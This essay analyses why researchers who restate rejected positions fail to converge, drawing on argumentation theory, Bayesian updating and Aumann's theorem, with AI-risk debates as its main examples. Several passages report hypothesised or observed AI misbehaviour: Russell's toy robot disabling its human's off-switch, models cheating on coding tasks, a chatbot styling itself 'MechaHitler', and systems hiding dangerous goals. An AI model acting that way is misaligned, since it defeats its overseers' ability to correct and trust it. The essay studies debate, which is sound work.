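# Why researchers who restate rejected positions fail to converge, and what can be done about it

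## What it means for two researchers to restate rejected positions

Researchers who disagree for a long time often repeat themselves. One side states its view, the other gives a reason for rejecting it, and at the next meeting the first side repeats the view in much the same words without answering the reason. When both sides do this, it can be called "mutual restatement". The pattern occurs in philosophy and in family quarrels, and it is easy to find in the dispute over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity, because so much of that dispute is in writing.

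Ruth and Anton are two invented AI researchers who have argued for years. Ruth says that capable systems will acquire dangerous goals. She argues that intelligence can serve almost any goal, and that a system that plans well will try to keep running and gather resources whatever its designers asked for, because both help with nearly everything. Anton says that people have always corrected technology as they went along. Early steam boilers exploded, engineers worked out why, and boilers got safer. He expects AI to go the same way.

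Ruth says again that intelligence can serve almost any goal, and Anton says again that technology gets corrected. Anton rejected Ruth's argument long ago because knowing that intelligence could serve any goal doesn't help him predict which goals engineers will actually build in. Ruth rejected his because a capable AI system, unlike a cracked boiler, might hide its faults and resist repair. Neither answers the other's objection today, so neither changes their mind.

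The invented pair is based on two real researchers. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public comment thread from 2019 about instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any final goal gives a machine the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, described a toy model in which a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee, a human might switch the robot off, and a button lets the robot disable the human first. The best policy in that model presses the button, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, replied that this would matter only if people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were foolish enough to leave out the safeguards. Russell answered that he had only stated what was optimal in the model as he defined it. LeCun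 compared the worry to building cars without brakes, which would be fatal but which nobody would have a reason to do. Russell wrote that the argument against him was "completely missing the point", and LeCun used the same phrase in reply.

### Three conditions

A speaker restates a rejected position when all of the following hold:

1. The listener already knows the position.
2. The listener has already rejected the ground that the speaker offers for it.
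3. The speaker does not answer the listener's reason for rejecting it.

The restatement is mutual when each side does this to the other. A researcher can fit this definition without being stubborn, acting in bad faith, or holding a wrong position.

Rejecting a reason is different from failing to understand it, and the parties can disagree about which has happened. Russell had told a magazine that people had explained the point to LeCun "in very simple terms". LeCun wrote in the thread that he understood it perfectly well and thought it relevant only to a fantasy world. A speaker who mistakes rejection for misunderstanding will repeat the same explanation more slowly, which gives the listener nothing new.

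Researchers can also easily believe they have answered an objection when they have only restated their position at greater length. A new example, plainer wording or a link to the full version may leave the objection unanswered. In a comment on *Against Interminable Arguments* (2016), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, a reader described the frustration of being told to read a hundred-page article, still thinking it wrong for the same reasons afterwards, and asking in vain for something that refutes the objection. The article explained the position more fully, but the disagreement did not come from ignorance of it.

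A reply can address an argument without refuting it. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier, as an example of people changing a bad objective once they saw the trouble. Russell replied that Facebook had put the wrong objective into an extremely powerful system, which was exactly what LeCun thought only very stupid people would do. This reply engages with LeCun's reason. One thread can therefore contain both restatement and real replies, so it is safer to apply the diagnosis to particular stretches of an exchange than to the whole. If a listener has rejected a ground without giving a reason, the speaker has nothing to answer yet and should ask for a reason.

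### Priors, odds and likelihood ratios

People stuck in these exchanges often say they "just have different priors". The term comes from probability theory, and a simple household example is enough to explain it.

Two flatmates wonder whether their neighbour is away for the weekend. One of them thinks it 20% likely. That figure is her prior: the probability she gives the claim before she takes a particular piece of evidence or argument into account. Odds express the same thing as the probability of the claim divided by the probability of its negation, so 20% is 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. Then the flatmates notice that the neighbour's car is gone. They agree that the car would be gone on 80% of the weekends when he is away and on 20% of the weekends when he is at home. The missing car is therefore four times as probable if he is away, and that 4 is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying prior odds by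 the likelihood ratio gives the new odds:

0.25 × 4 = 1

Her odds are now 1, so her posterior, the probability she gives the claim after seeing the evidence, is 50%. The other flatmate started at 80%, or odds of 4. The same evidence raises his odds to 16, or about 94%.

Both flatmates reasoned correctly from the same evidence and gave it the same weight, but they still disagree. A dispute is about priors when the parties agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis but started with different probabilities for the hypotheses themselves. Suppose the second flatmate had instead said, "He lends that car to his sister every weekend." The car would then be gone whether or not he was away, so the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the two would be disagreeing about what the evidence shows.

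Ruth and Anton's disagreement is harder to classify. Anton cites a long record of corrected technologies, which gives him a low prior that any new one will prove impossible to correct. Ruth can accept every item in that record and deny that it tells anyone much about a machine that makes its own plans. Whether they differ in their priors or over the weight of evidence depends on which piece of evidence they are considering, because a prior already reflects the evidence that came before it. Researchers who stop at "We have different priors" therefore stop too early, since they usually have earlier reasons that nobody has laid out.

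Some of the disagreement may be about how much risk is acceptable. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who acted as facilitator in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, suggested that LeCun and his co-author Tony Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability that people can fix the problem, while Russell was unwilling to take the remaining risk. Two people can agree on the probability and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable, and more evidence about the probability will not resolve that disagreement.

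### Four outcomes

Whether a discussion has failed depends on what one wanted from it.

Most people take convergence to mean agreement, which Ruth and Anton plainly lack. They could agree without either of them winning, if both concluded that the evidence doesn't settle the question and suspended judgment. *Resolution of Deep Disagreement* recounts that the philosopher Richard Feldman considers this the proper resolution in some cases.

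Mutual understanding requires only that each side can state the other's view, and the reasons for it, in terms the other accepts. Bengio attempted this for the whole group by summarizing the exchange as he understood it. Zador agreed with much of the summary. LeCun corrected it, adding, for instance, that the defensive machines he had proposed against rogue AI would be more like police than an army, with authority over AI systems and not over people. A summary that prompts such corrections serves its purpose, even though LeCun and Russell continued to dispute the main question afterward.

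A discussion can also show the parties which premise divides them. Bengio thought the argument came down to whether people can handle value misalignment, the gap between the objective a machine pursues and what people actually want. Sometimes finding the dividing premise takes years, and someone else does it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated whether AI would advance in a sudden local leap, and *Karate Kid and Realistic Expectations for Disagreement Resolution* judges that their debate never really resolved. But the post also says a later piece by the AI researcher Paul Christiano helped some people stop "talking past each other" and focus on what the rival models would predict.

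The remaining outcome is a workable joint decision, which doesn't require agreement on the underlying question. Muntigl (2024), in *Conflict Talk in the 21st Century*, reproduces a family argument over a teenager's curfew. The father proposes a phone call at half past ten and a return home by half past eleven. The daughter says she doesn't like this, and the mother answers that the parents don't exactly like it either. The family can adopt the rule without anyone changing their opinion about proper bedtimes. Ruth and Anton could similarly settle on a test that a system must pass before release, Ruth because she expects the system to fail and Anton because he expects it to pass.

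One of these outcomes can easily occur without the others, so a person who watches for only one can misread what happened. Vuchinich, as Muntigl reports, found that conflicts at family dinners end in five ways: one party submits, a dominant third party steps in, the parties compromise, they reach a stand-off, or somebody withdraws. People often submit without changing their minds, so submission can be mistaken for agreement. A stand-off may leave both sides understanding each other better, even though it looks like failure.

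### What a newcomer gets from it

The three conditions concern a particular listener, so the same sentence can be a restatement to one person and new to another. A student who overhears Ruth and Anton may be hearing both positions for the first time. *Against Interminable Arguments* makes this point about online communities, where newcomers are less likely to know the arguments, are not yet bored by them, and can mistake a regular's refusal to engage "for the 9000th time" for a refusal to engage at all. *Cultural Diversity, Cognitive Breaks, And Deep Disagreement* (2010), a conference paper on argumentation, adds that purely polemical exchanges may, under some conditions, clarify the issue and the opposing positions for a wider audience.

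However, while the student learns what each side holds, she learns very little about why the other side was unmoved, because people who restate their positions leave that out. Ruth could supply it by explaining Anton's objection and what she thinks is wrong with it. She would then be answering Anton, who might also find that worth listening to. An index of the arguments on both sides, which the commenter with the hundred-page article wished for, would probably teach better than watching the quarrel live.

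### Neighbouring names

The pattern has no settled name. Scholars in several fields have named similar patterns, and the differences matter because each name is tied to a theory.

Conversation analysts, who study recorded talk turn by turn, come nearest to describing this. Muntigl describes what they call "primitive argument" or "quarreling", which consists mainly in "the recycling of opposing propositions". In his example, a father says that the curfew is not out of line, his daughter says that it is, and he says that it's not. Ruth and Anton do slightly better because each gives a reason, but each repeats the same reason every time. *Against Interminable Arguments* gives a similar example from *Fiddler on the Roof*, in which a whole town shouts "Horse!" and "Mule!" about an old sale, but it distinguishes interminable arguments from productive discussions by motive. Its writer joins a productive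 discussion because he wants to, and an interminable argument because he feels he has to.

Communication researchers use the term "serial arguments", which *A review and integration of research on serial arguments* (Li and Worley, 2023) defines as conflicts that recur about the same topic, within the same relationship, without being resolved. A serial argument does not have to involve restatement, because a couple could bring a new reason every time.

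Robert Fogelin introduced the term "deep disagreement" in 1985 for disputes that arise from a clash of underlying principles. He distinguished these from cases where somebody is merely stubborn, and held that the parties to a deep disagreement may be unbiased, consistent and rigorous and still be unable to settle it by argument. Philosophers have disputed what the term covers ever since. *Resolution of Deep Disagreement* distinguishes two readings of Fogelin, one in which deeply held framework principles make rational argument impossible and another in which the obstacle is a lack of common ground. Melchior (2024), in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*, proposes dropping the notion altogether, arguing that philosophers have been analysing a technical term as if it were an everyday concept like knowledge.

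Anyone can check a transcript for restatement, but calling a dispute a deep disagreement makes a claim about its cause. Ruth and Anton may have conflicting first principles, or they may simply never have answered each other. We can't tell which from the repetition alone, nor can we conclude that the dispute is hopeless. Billon and Vellozzo (2022) knew of no direct argument that persistent disputes in philosophy must be pointless simply because they persist, although many philosophers have had that intuition.

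### From diagnosis to decision

Someone who recognises the pattern should first check that the fault is restatement and not begging the question, which is arguing from a premise that only someone who already accepts the conclusion could accept. They should then work out whether anything in the exchange could have changed either side's probability. If nothing could, the parties need to find the premise that divides them before they choose forecasts that bear on it, because forecasts chosen earlier tend to test something neither side cares about. If no forecast will do, they may be able to design a study together. Finally, they have to judge whether more discussion is worth the time, and how to act if they still disagree.

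Practical deadlines do not follow this order. If Ruth and Anton's laboratory has to decide on Friday whether to release a system, they need a decision both can work with by then, whatever they have managed to locate.

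## How to tell restatement from begging the question

When Ruth tells Anton for the tenth time that intelligence can serve almost any goal, he may complain that she is begging the question. He would probably be wrong, and the mistake matters because Ruth would need a new argument if hers begged the question. If she is only restating it, the argument may be good, and she needs to answer Anton's objection instead.

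Logicians use "begging the question" to name a fault in reasoning, although in everyday English the phrase often means "raising the question". Logicians still disagree about what the fault is.

### What logicians mean by it

The phrase "begging the question" comes from a rule of the formal debates that Aristotle describes in his *Topics*. One person defends a thesis, and an opponent tries to refute it by asking yes-or-no questions and drawing a contradiction from the answers. The opponent may not ask the defender to grant the point at issue, or anything so close to it that granting one means granting the other. In the *Prior Analytics*, Aristotle explains the fault by saying that we know some truths directly and others only through something else, and that someone begs the question when he tries to prove "by means of itself what is not known by means of itself". Ritola (2009), in *Two Accounts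 of Begging the Question*, traces one of the main modern accounts to that passage.

On the simplest modern account, an argument begs the question when its premise and conclusion are equivalent. Suppose someone argues that free speech benefits the state because it is in the community's interest that people may say what they think. The second half repeats the first in other words. *Wilson On Circular Arguments* (1998) argues against this equivalence view, which the philosopher Wilson defends, and for a "dependency" view, on which the premise need only rest on the conclusion in some way.

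An exchange that Ritola takes from the literature shows why equivalence is too narrow. A bank manager asks a loan applicant for a credit reference, and the applicant offers Mrs. Smith. The manager doesn't know Mrs. Smith and asks how she can know that Mrs. Smith can be trusted. "Oh, I assure you she can," says the applicant. "The applicant is trustworthy" and "Mrs. Smith is trustworthy" are different claims, but a manager who based her belief in each on the other would be reasoning in a circle.

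Philosophers who accept the dependency view disagree about what has to depend on what. Ritola distinguishes an objective account, developed by John Biro, from a subjective one, developed by David Sanford and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. On the objective account, an argument begs the question if nobody could justifiably believe one of its premises without first having justification for the conclusion. In Ritola's example, a person argues that there is a God because they clearly perceive that there is one. Suppose we knew that the world was run either by God, in which case perception is reliable, or by a demon, in which case it isn't. Nobody could then trust the perception without already having reason to believe in God, so the argument fails for everyone.

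On the subjective account, whether an argument begs the question depends on how a particular person came to hold the premise. In Sinnott-Armstrong's 1999 version, an argument begs the question if the person's belief in the premise depends on believing the conclusion, or on the reason for believing the conclusion. For example, two speakers might both argue, "Jones is a man who has never married, so Jones is a bachelor". The first decided from Jones's looks that he was a bachelor, inferred that he had never married, forgot making that inference, and now offers the fact that Jones never married as proof that he is a bachelor. The second learned from the municipal register that Jones had never married. Only the first speaker begs the question, although both use the same words.

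Ritola argues for keeping both accounts, because two careful philosophers can see that the premise of the argument about God depends on the conclusion even if they believe neither. The subjective account misses this fault, since neither philosopher holds a belief in the premise that rests on the conclusion.

The dialectical accounts go back to Aristotle's game. LibreTexts' *Begging the Question*, a textbook chapter, says that to convince someone we must use premises they accept, because even a valid argument from other premises gives them no reason to believe the conclusion. Douglas Walton, a theorist of argumentation, treated begging the question as a way of evading the burden of proof. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who founded a theory of discussion called pragma-dialectics, treated it as a breach of the rule that a party may not present a premise as an agreed starting point when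 the other party has not agreed to it. Sanford leans this way too. In *Begging the Question* he writes that the charge usually depends on what the listener, or "the sort of person" the speaker is addressing, believes.

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford used probability to analyse circular arguments. One of their examples is, roughly, that electrons exist because we see tracks in a cloud chamber, and such tracks are signatures of electrons. The second clause takes electrons for granted, so the argument looks circular, but the tracks are still evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a listener gives electrons a 20% probability, and thinks the tracks 90% probable if electrons exist and 10% probable if they don't. The likelihood ratio is 9, so her odds rise from 0.25 to 2.25 and her probability to about 69%. Hahn and Oaksford compare this with the argument that God exists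 because the Bible says so and the Bible is the word of God. The form is the same, and any difference in strength comes from how probable the listener thinks such a book would be if there were no God. On their account, circularity alone doesn't make an argument worthless. But an argument that only rewords its conclusion, like the one about free speech, contains no observation to update on.

### A fault in an argument and a fault in an exchange

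Biro and Siegel distinguish an argument, which is an abstract arrangement of premises and a conclusion, from arguing, which people do, usually to persuade an audience of a claim it does not already endorse. Begging the question is a fault in a single argument or in one person's use of it. Mckeon (2015) locates the fault in the use, where someone presents an argument as showing an inference, but the premises are circular, so there is no such inference to show.

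Whichever account of begging the question one prefers, a reader can detect it by examining a single speech. Restatement, by the three conditions already given, takes at least three turns. Ruth states her position, Anton rejects it for a reason, and Ruth states it again without answering him. The fault lies in the relation between her second statement and his objection, so a reader can't find it by examining her premises alone.

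People can therefore restate positions without arguing at all. The father and daughter who contradicted each other about whether the curfew was out of line gave no premises, so neither could have begged the question. People can also restate a sound argument. Suppose an accountant tells the owner of a small firm that it will run out of money in five months, because it has £50,000 and loses £10,000 a month. The owner replies that a large customer is about to pay an old bill. The accountant does the sum again. His argument doesn't assume its conclusion, and if the customer is bankrupt, he is right, but he hasn't answered the owner's point about the customer.

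Someone can equally beg the question without restating anything, by offering a circular argument to a stranger who has never heard it.

The most serious objection to this contrast comes from the dialectical accounts. If begging the question means using a premise the other person hasn't granted, then every argument from a rejected premise begs the question. Ruth and Anton would both be doing so, and "mutual restatement" would just be a new name for two people begging the question in turn.

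If this objection were right, an opponent could turn any argument into a fallacy by refusing a premise. A prosecutor who relied on a DNA match would beg the question as soon as the defendant said he didn't believe in DNA, and would stop doing so if the defendant relented, although the evidence hadn't changed. The textbook is right that an argument won't convince someone who refuses one of its premises, but it doesn't follow that the argument gives nobody a reason to accept its conclusion.

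This report therefore uses a narrower definition, under which a premise begs the question if it already assumes the conclusion or if only someone who accepted the conclusion could accept it. The defendant's premise about DNA does not beg the question under this definition, since plenty of people accept DNA evidence before they have any opinion about his guilt. Sanford's phrase "the sort of person" allows the same correction, because one can ask what a reasonable doubter would grant, whatever this particular doubter refuses.

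Pragma-dialectics doesn't support the objection either. Its rule forbids treating a disputed premise as agreed, but a speaker who notices the dispute may still put the premise forward as a claim to defend, and the discussion then moves to that claim. If Ruth instead keeps treating her premise as common ground after Anton has rejected it, van Eemeren and Grootendorst could fault her for both begging the question and restating. Either way, the repair is to defend the premise. *Petitio Principii*, a Lander University teaching page, calls circular argument the epistemic fault and begging the question the dialectical one. People who use the words this way will say "begging the question" where this reference uses "restatement", so it helps to ask an accuser which fault they mean.

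### Moore's hands

G. E. Moore's proof of an external world helps distinguish an argument that fails to justify its conclusion from one that fails to persuade its audience. In a lecture published in 1939, Moore set out to prove that things exist outside our minds. He held up one hand and said "Here is one hand", held up the other and said "and here is another", and concluded that external things exist. He thought this was a proof because the premises differ from the conclusion, he knew them to be true, and the conclusion follows from them. He conceded that he could not prove the premises, but held that people can know things they cannot prove.

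Most readers feel that something is wrong with the proof, but they disagree about what. Crispin Wright argues that it cannot supply a first justification for its conclusion. Suppose you see a player kick a ball into a net and hear the crowd roar. You have reason to believe that someone has scored, but only if you already have reason to believe that a match is going on. If the scene might be a film shoot, the roar is no evidence of a goal. So you can't find out whether there is a match by arguing "there was a goal, therefore there is a match." Similarly, in Wright's view, the experience of seeing a hand supports "here is a hand" only for someone already entitled to believe in a material world.

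James Pryor disagrees. He holds that seeing a hand directly justifies believing that there is a hand, as long as one has no reason to distrust the experience. One doesn't first need a justification for believing in the external world. People with no doubts about the external world can therefore properly infer from their hands that it exists, but sceptics can't, because their doubt stops them from rationally relying on what they see. On his view, Moore's argument justifies its conclusion but is useless against sceptics, who are the only people anyone would want to use it on.

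If Wright is correct, Moore needs a different argument. If Pryor is correct, Moore can keep his argument but needs to deal with the sceptic's doubts. The sceptic could be unmoved in either case. Similarly, the fact that Anton is unmoved is weak evidence about whether Ruth's premises support her conclusion. To find out, we'd have to look at the premises and at his reasons for rejecting them.

### Running an argument backwards

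Moore and the sceptic can both accept that if Moore knows he has hands, then he knows there is an external world. Moore affirms the first part and infers the second, an argument form called modus ponens. The sceptic denies the second part and infers that the first is false, which is called modus tollens. Philosophers describe this by saying that one person's modus ponens is another's modus tollens.

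A valid argument only rules out certain combinations of belief. Suppose two people are certain that if P is true, Q is true. Neither can then consistently think P more probable than Q. One gives P 80%, so she must give Q at least 80%, and the other gives Q 10%, so he must give P at most 10%. Both can meet this requirement and still disagree about P and Q indefinitely. Someone who had given P 80% and Q 10% without noticing the connection would have to change at least one figure, but logic doesn't determine which.

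In a real dispute over AI risk, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that superintelligent AI built with methods like today's would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest at one point that they favour enhancing human intelligence. Barnett and colleagues infer that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AIs, provided the AIs are morally similar to humans. Tristan, commenting on a forum copy of the essay, reasoned in the opposite direction. He had no doubt that one superintelligent human would also carry a high risk of disaster, because that human would have preferences Tristan didn't share.

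Another reply disputes the conditional itself. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, an annotated copy of the same essay, S.K. argues that superintelligent humans would be easier to align because they would keep most human instincts, and that a single superintelligent human could not destroy humanity and rebuild civilisation alone. This reply is more useful to Mechanize Work than a bare denial because it gives them a difference between the two cases to argue about.

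### Paradigms and deep disagreements

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, thought that whole scientific communities could end up like Moore and the sceptic. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) he used "paradigm" for the shared achievements from which scientists learn what to study and what counts as a solution. When paradigms compete, he wrote, "each group uses its own paradigm to argue in that paradigm's defense." He called such arguments circular but thought they were still useful, because they can show an outsider what research would look like from inside the paradigm. They can't compel agreement from someone who refuses to reason from within it.

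One of his cases is a dispute between the French chemists Berthollet and Proust around 1800. Proust held that elements combine into compounds only in fixed proportions. Berthollet produced substances whose proportions varied, and Proust replied that these were physical mixtures, not compounds. Each could describe every result in his own terms, so more results of the same kind didn't settle the dispute. If "compound" simply meant "substance with fixed proportions", Proust's law would be true by definition, and using it against Berthollet would beg the question.

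John Dalton's atomic theory, on which atoms combine in small whole numbers, changed the situation. Chemists had recorded the two oxides of carbon as 56% and 72% oxygen by weight. When they recalculated the figures as Dalton's theory suggested, they found that one weight of carbon combined with either 1.3 or 2.6 weights of oxygen, a ratio of one to two. A chemist who had not taken a side in the dispute could appreciate that result. Kuhn himself later stressed that rival scientists share values such as accuracy, scope and simplicity, even though they weigh them differently, so their arguments are seldom completely circular.

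Robert Fogelin went further and claimed that argument works only against a background of shared beliefs and shared ways of settling questions. Where that background is missing, the parties can only try to persuade each other by other means. One of his examples is abortion, where two people may agree on all the biology and still disagree about the moral status of the foetus because each relies on a network of other commitments. Such a deep disagreement would produce plenty of restatement even if neither party committed a fallacy.

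Andrew Lugg replied in 1986 that common ground is often a product of argument, so its absence at the start doesn't show that argument is hopeless. The two sides can retreat to claims that neither disputes and work forward again. David Adams asked in 2005 how the parties can know that their disagreement is deep. He answered that in practical fields such as medical decision-making, they have reason to carry on as if it were not deep, even if it is. Adams's point seems more useful for researchers, who can't tell from repetition alone whether their disagreement is deep.

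### A short test

Someone reading a transcript can ask these questions about each speaker separately:

1. Has the speaker given any reason? If not, there is no argument to assess, and the listener should ask for one.
2. Could a reasonable person who was undecided about the conclusion accept the reason? If not, the argument begs the question and the speaker needs a different premise.
3. Has this listener already heard the reason and said why they reject it? If not, the speaker is informing the listener and hasn't restated anything yet.
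4. Does the speaker's latest turn answer what the listener said? If not, the speaker is restating a rejected position.

The restatement is mutual only if both speakers fail the last question. The second question is about an undecided person so that a stubborn listener can't determine the answer alone.

Ruth and Anton both pass the second question. Many people with no opinion about AI risk could accept Ruth's premise that intelligence can serve almost any goal. Anyone can check Anton's premise, that people have corrected past technologies, without knowing what will happen with AI. Both fail the fourth question because neither has ever answered the other's objection.

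Under pressure, though, either of them could start begging the question. Anton might strengthen his premise to "people can correct every technology, and AI is a technology". Anyone who doubts that people can correct AI will therefore doubt that they can correct every technology. Ruth might say that a system looks safe only because it is hiding its goals, and that we know it is hiding them because they are dangerous. Repetition encourages such changes, so a reader should apply the test to the current version of the argument rather than the one they remember.

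### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

The dispute over the November 2025 essay is messier. Barnett and colleagues, who wrote it, run Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy. Their main complaint is that the book relies on parables and an analogy with evolution, when evidence from present systems should support a theory about the results of present training methods. They don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems.

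Yudkowsky and Soares reject that standard. In a passage the essay quotes, they call language models "noisy sources of evidence" because companies repeatedly train them to sound friendly, so a friendly manner reveals little about their underlying goals. Yudkowsky had argued this more fully twenty months before the essay, in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (2024). There, a spokesman for a Ponzi scheme says that investors have always got back 144% of their money after two years, and dismisses every doubt as mere theory. An "Epistemologist" answers that honest and dishonest managers would both pay the early investors, so predicting future payments from past ones also requires a theory. He adds that "this coin always lands heads" is not a better theory than "this coin is fair" just because the next toss has a 50% chance of refuting the first and no single toss can refute the second.

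Neither side begs the question here, because each can defend its standard of evidence without first assuming that AI will be safe or that it won't. A person undecided about AI risk could accept both that theories should be supported by evidence from systems we can examine and that training a system to sound friendly makes it sound friendly whatever its goals.

They do restate in places. The essay never addresses the coin, although it repeats the demand for falsifiability that the coin was meant to answer. S.K. restates too. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares explain data only after the fact and never make clear predictions in advance. S.K. responds that nobody knows of a goal one could give an AI without disastrous results, which is the position under dispute and contains no prediction. Where the essay argues that engineers can make AI safe by repeated testing and repair,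 S.K. retells *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company does this and still ends up with a hostile system. The retelling is unlikely to persuade people who have just objected to stories. S.K. would have done better to state the story's underlying reason on its own, which is that testers might miss the fault if they couldn't read the intermediate system's reasoning.

Other parts contain real replies. The essay says that the theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch one. S.K. answers that no known model could survive without humans or take over, so a model would gain nothing by trying, which explains why the theory's supporters would not have expected plots yet. The essay also argues that evolution is a poor analogy because it can only adjust the genome, while training adjusts every parameter of a network. A commenter under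 the forum copy replies that trainers adjust the parameters through a loss function and an update rule simple enough to fit into DNA, so they have much less fine control than the essay supposes. Another commenter objects to the standard itself, saying that many of the risk arguments are necessarily logical, and that when researchers produce a dangerous behaviour in the laboratory, people dismiss it as a toy.

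Barnett and colleagues answer the idea of hidden motives with the example of a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. He might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. This is closer to Yudkowsky's argument than either side acknowledges. Both agree that good behaviour is compatible with bad motives, and both rely on how common the bad motives are. Barnett and colleagues have in mind a coworker, and most coworkers are harmless, while Yudkowsky has in mind a fund with implausible returns. It would be more useful for the two sides to argue about which of these a trained AI more closely resembles than about who is the empiricist.

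The argument over "alien" motives comes closest to begging the question. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour that they say a theory of alien drives would predict, including a chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler" and models cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of it is distinctly human, since Hitler was a human being. S.K. counters that almost no ordinary person would respond to a badly worded instruction by playing Hitler. As with Proust's mixtures, each side can describe the same behaviour in its own terms. If either side uses its theory to classify a behaviour as alien or human, it can't then use that behaviour to support the theory. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on what an alien motive would look like.

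Much of the forum thread did none of this. It was about how much Yudkowsky earns and whether the founders of an AI company can think clearly about AI, and one participant regretted that the essay had so far drawn only one comment on its substance. A defender in *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, another dispute over the same charge, did better. When a critic wanted a clearer argument, the defender recommended a report by Joseph Carlsmith that sets out the case as premises and a conclusion. The defender also granted that *Superintelligence*, an earlier book on the danger, would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true.

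## Why repeating a known position changes neither side's probability

Ruth's argument doesn't beg the question, so it can shift people's views, and it may have shifted Anton's slightly when he first heard it. It no longer does, and the arithmetic of odds shows that this can happen even if he isn't stubborn.

### What a restatement is worth as evidence

Suppose Ruth claims that capable systems will acquire dangerous goals, and Anton gives this claim a probability of 10%. Before their next meeting, he estimates a 99% chance that she will repeat her argument if the claim is true and a 98% chance if it is false. The second figure is so high because she has believed the claim for years. The likelihood ratio is 99/98, or about 1.01, so when she repeats the argument, his probability rises from 10% to about 10.1%.

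Suppose she had surprised Anton by saying that she no longer believed the claim. He gave that a 1% chance if the claim is true and a 2% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio would have been 0.5, and his probability would have dropped from 10% to about 5.3%. If he averages the two probabilities he could have ended up with, weighting each by how likely he thought that outcome was, he gets exactly 10% again. For anyone who updates by the rules of probability, this weighted average always equals their current probability. An outcome you were nearly sure of therefore can't move you far, because the unlikely alternative would have to move you far enough in the other direction to balance it.

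Anton would also be wrong to count the argument again each time he heard it. Suppose he judged that the argument warranted doubling his odds when he first heard it. If he doubled them again at each of the next nine hearings, he would multiply his original odds by 1,024, and his probability would rise from 10% to over 99%, even though he learned nothing after the first hearing.

This calculation treats Ruth's statement as an event to be explained, but it also contains an argument that Anton can think through. A perfect reasoner would see every consequence of a premise on first hearing it, but Anton might notice a step on the fifth hearing that he had missed before, so a restatement can be worth a little more than the calculation suggests. It could also matter that Ruth has read ten years of new results and still holds her view, if Anton thinks those results would have changed her mind had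 she been wrong. In that case the evidence comes from the results, and she would do better to present them at the meeting.

### Aumann's theorem

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), point out that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. So if Ruth and Anton respect each other, just exchanging probabilities ought to bring them closer. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved a stronger result in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976): "people with the same priors cannot agree to disagree."

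More exactly, if two people start with the same prior, update it correctly, and have common knowledge of each other's posteriors for some claim, then those posteriors are equal, even if they have seen quite different evidence. "Common knowledge" means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their posteriors and trust each other have common knowledge of them.

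Let P be the smallest event that is common knowledge between Ruth and Anton. P covers several possibilities about what Ruth has privately seen. Her probability for the claim is the same number, q₁, in every one of them, because otherwise it wouldn't be common knowledge. Averaging q₁ over those possibilities gives q₁, so the probability of the claim given P is q₁. The same reasoning about Anton's private information shows that the probability of the claim given P is also his probability, q₂. Ruth and Anton share a prior, so they have the same probability for the claim given P, and q₁ = q₂.

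Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. One of Aumann's examples, retold here with a four-sided die, shows this. The die has landed on 1, and the claim is that it landed on 1 or 4. Ruth has learned only that it was 1 or 2, so her probability is 1/2. Anton has learned only that it wasn't 4, so his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, yet the two still differ. But Anton can't be sure that Ruth knows his probability. As far as he knows, the die could have landed on 3, in which case Ruth would know only that it was 3 or 4 and couldn't tell whether his probability was 1/3 or 1.

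Ruth first says "a half", which she would have said however the die had landed, so Anton learns nothing. Anton then says "a third". Ruth already knew that the die hadn't landed on 4, so she says "a half" again. This tells Anton that it landed on 1 or 2, because if it had landed on 3, his announcement would have ruled out the 4 for her and she would have said "zero". He therefore moves to a half as well. Ruth's repetition changed his probability because he had thought she might say something else.

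According to Wikipedia, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such dialogues end in agreement whenever the number of possible states is finite. Aumann had already described the process with a coin. Two people start out thinking every possible bias is equally likely, and each makes one private toss. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange figures, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, a figure of 2/3 could come from one toss or from four. Each may then reasonably give more weight to their own figure, so they need more rounds to agree.

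Polemarchakis showed that when two people tell each other their probabilities, any two finite sequences of figures can occur, provided they have the same length and end on the same number. Two people could announce 20% and 70% to each other fifty times and agree on the fifty-first. So repetition alone doesn't show that nobody is learning. A listener can learn from a repeated figure if, as far as they knew, the speaker might have given a different one.

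### Which condition fails

Ruth and Anton have exchanged figures for years and still disagree, so at least one of Aumann's conditions fails for them. Perhaps they don't trust each other's figures. Researchers sometimes state a probability for effect, and a listener who suspects this can't treat the number as a summary of what the speaker knows. Or perhaps one of them thinks the other reasons badly. Aumann noticed that people who respect each other "disagree heartily" about probabilities, but he considered this inconclusive as evidence against common priors, because each may believe the other makes systematic mistakes. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think.

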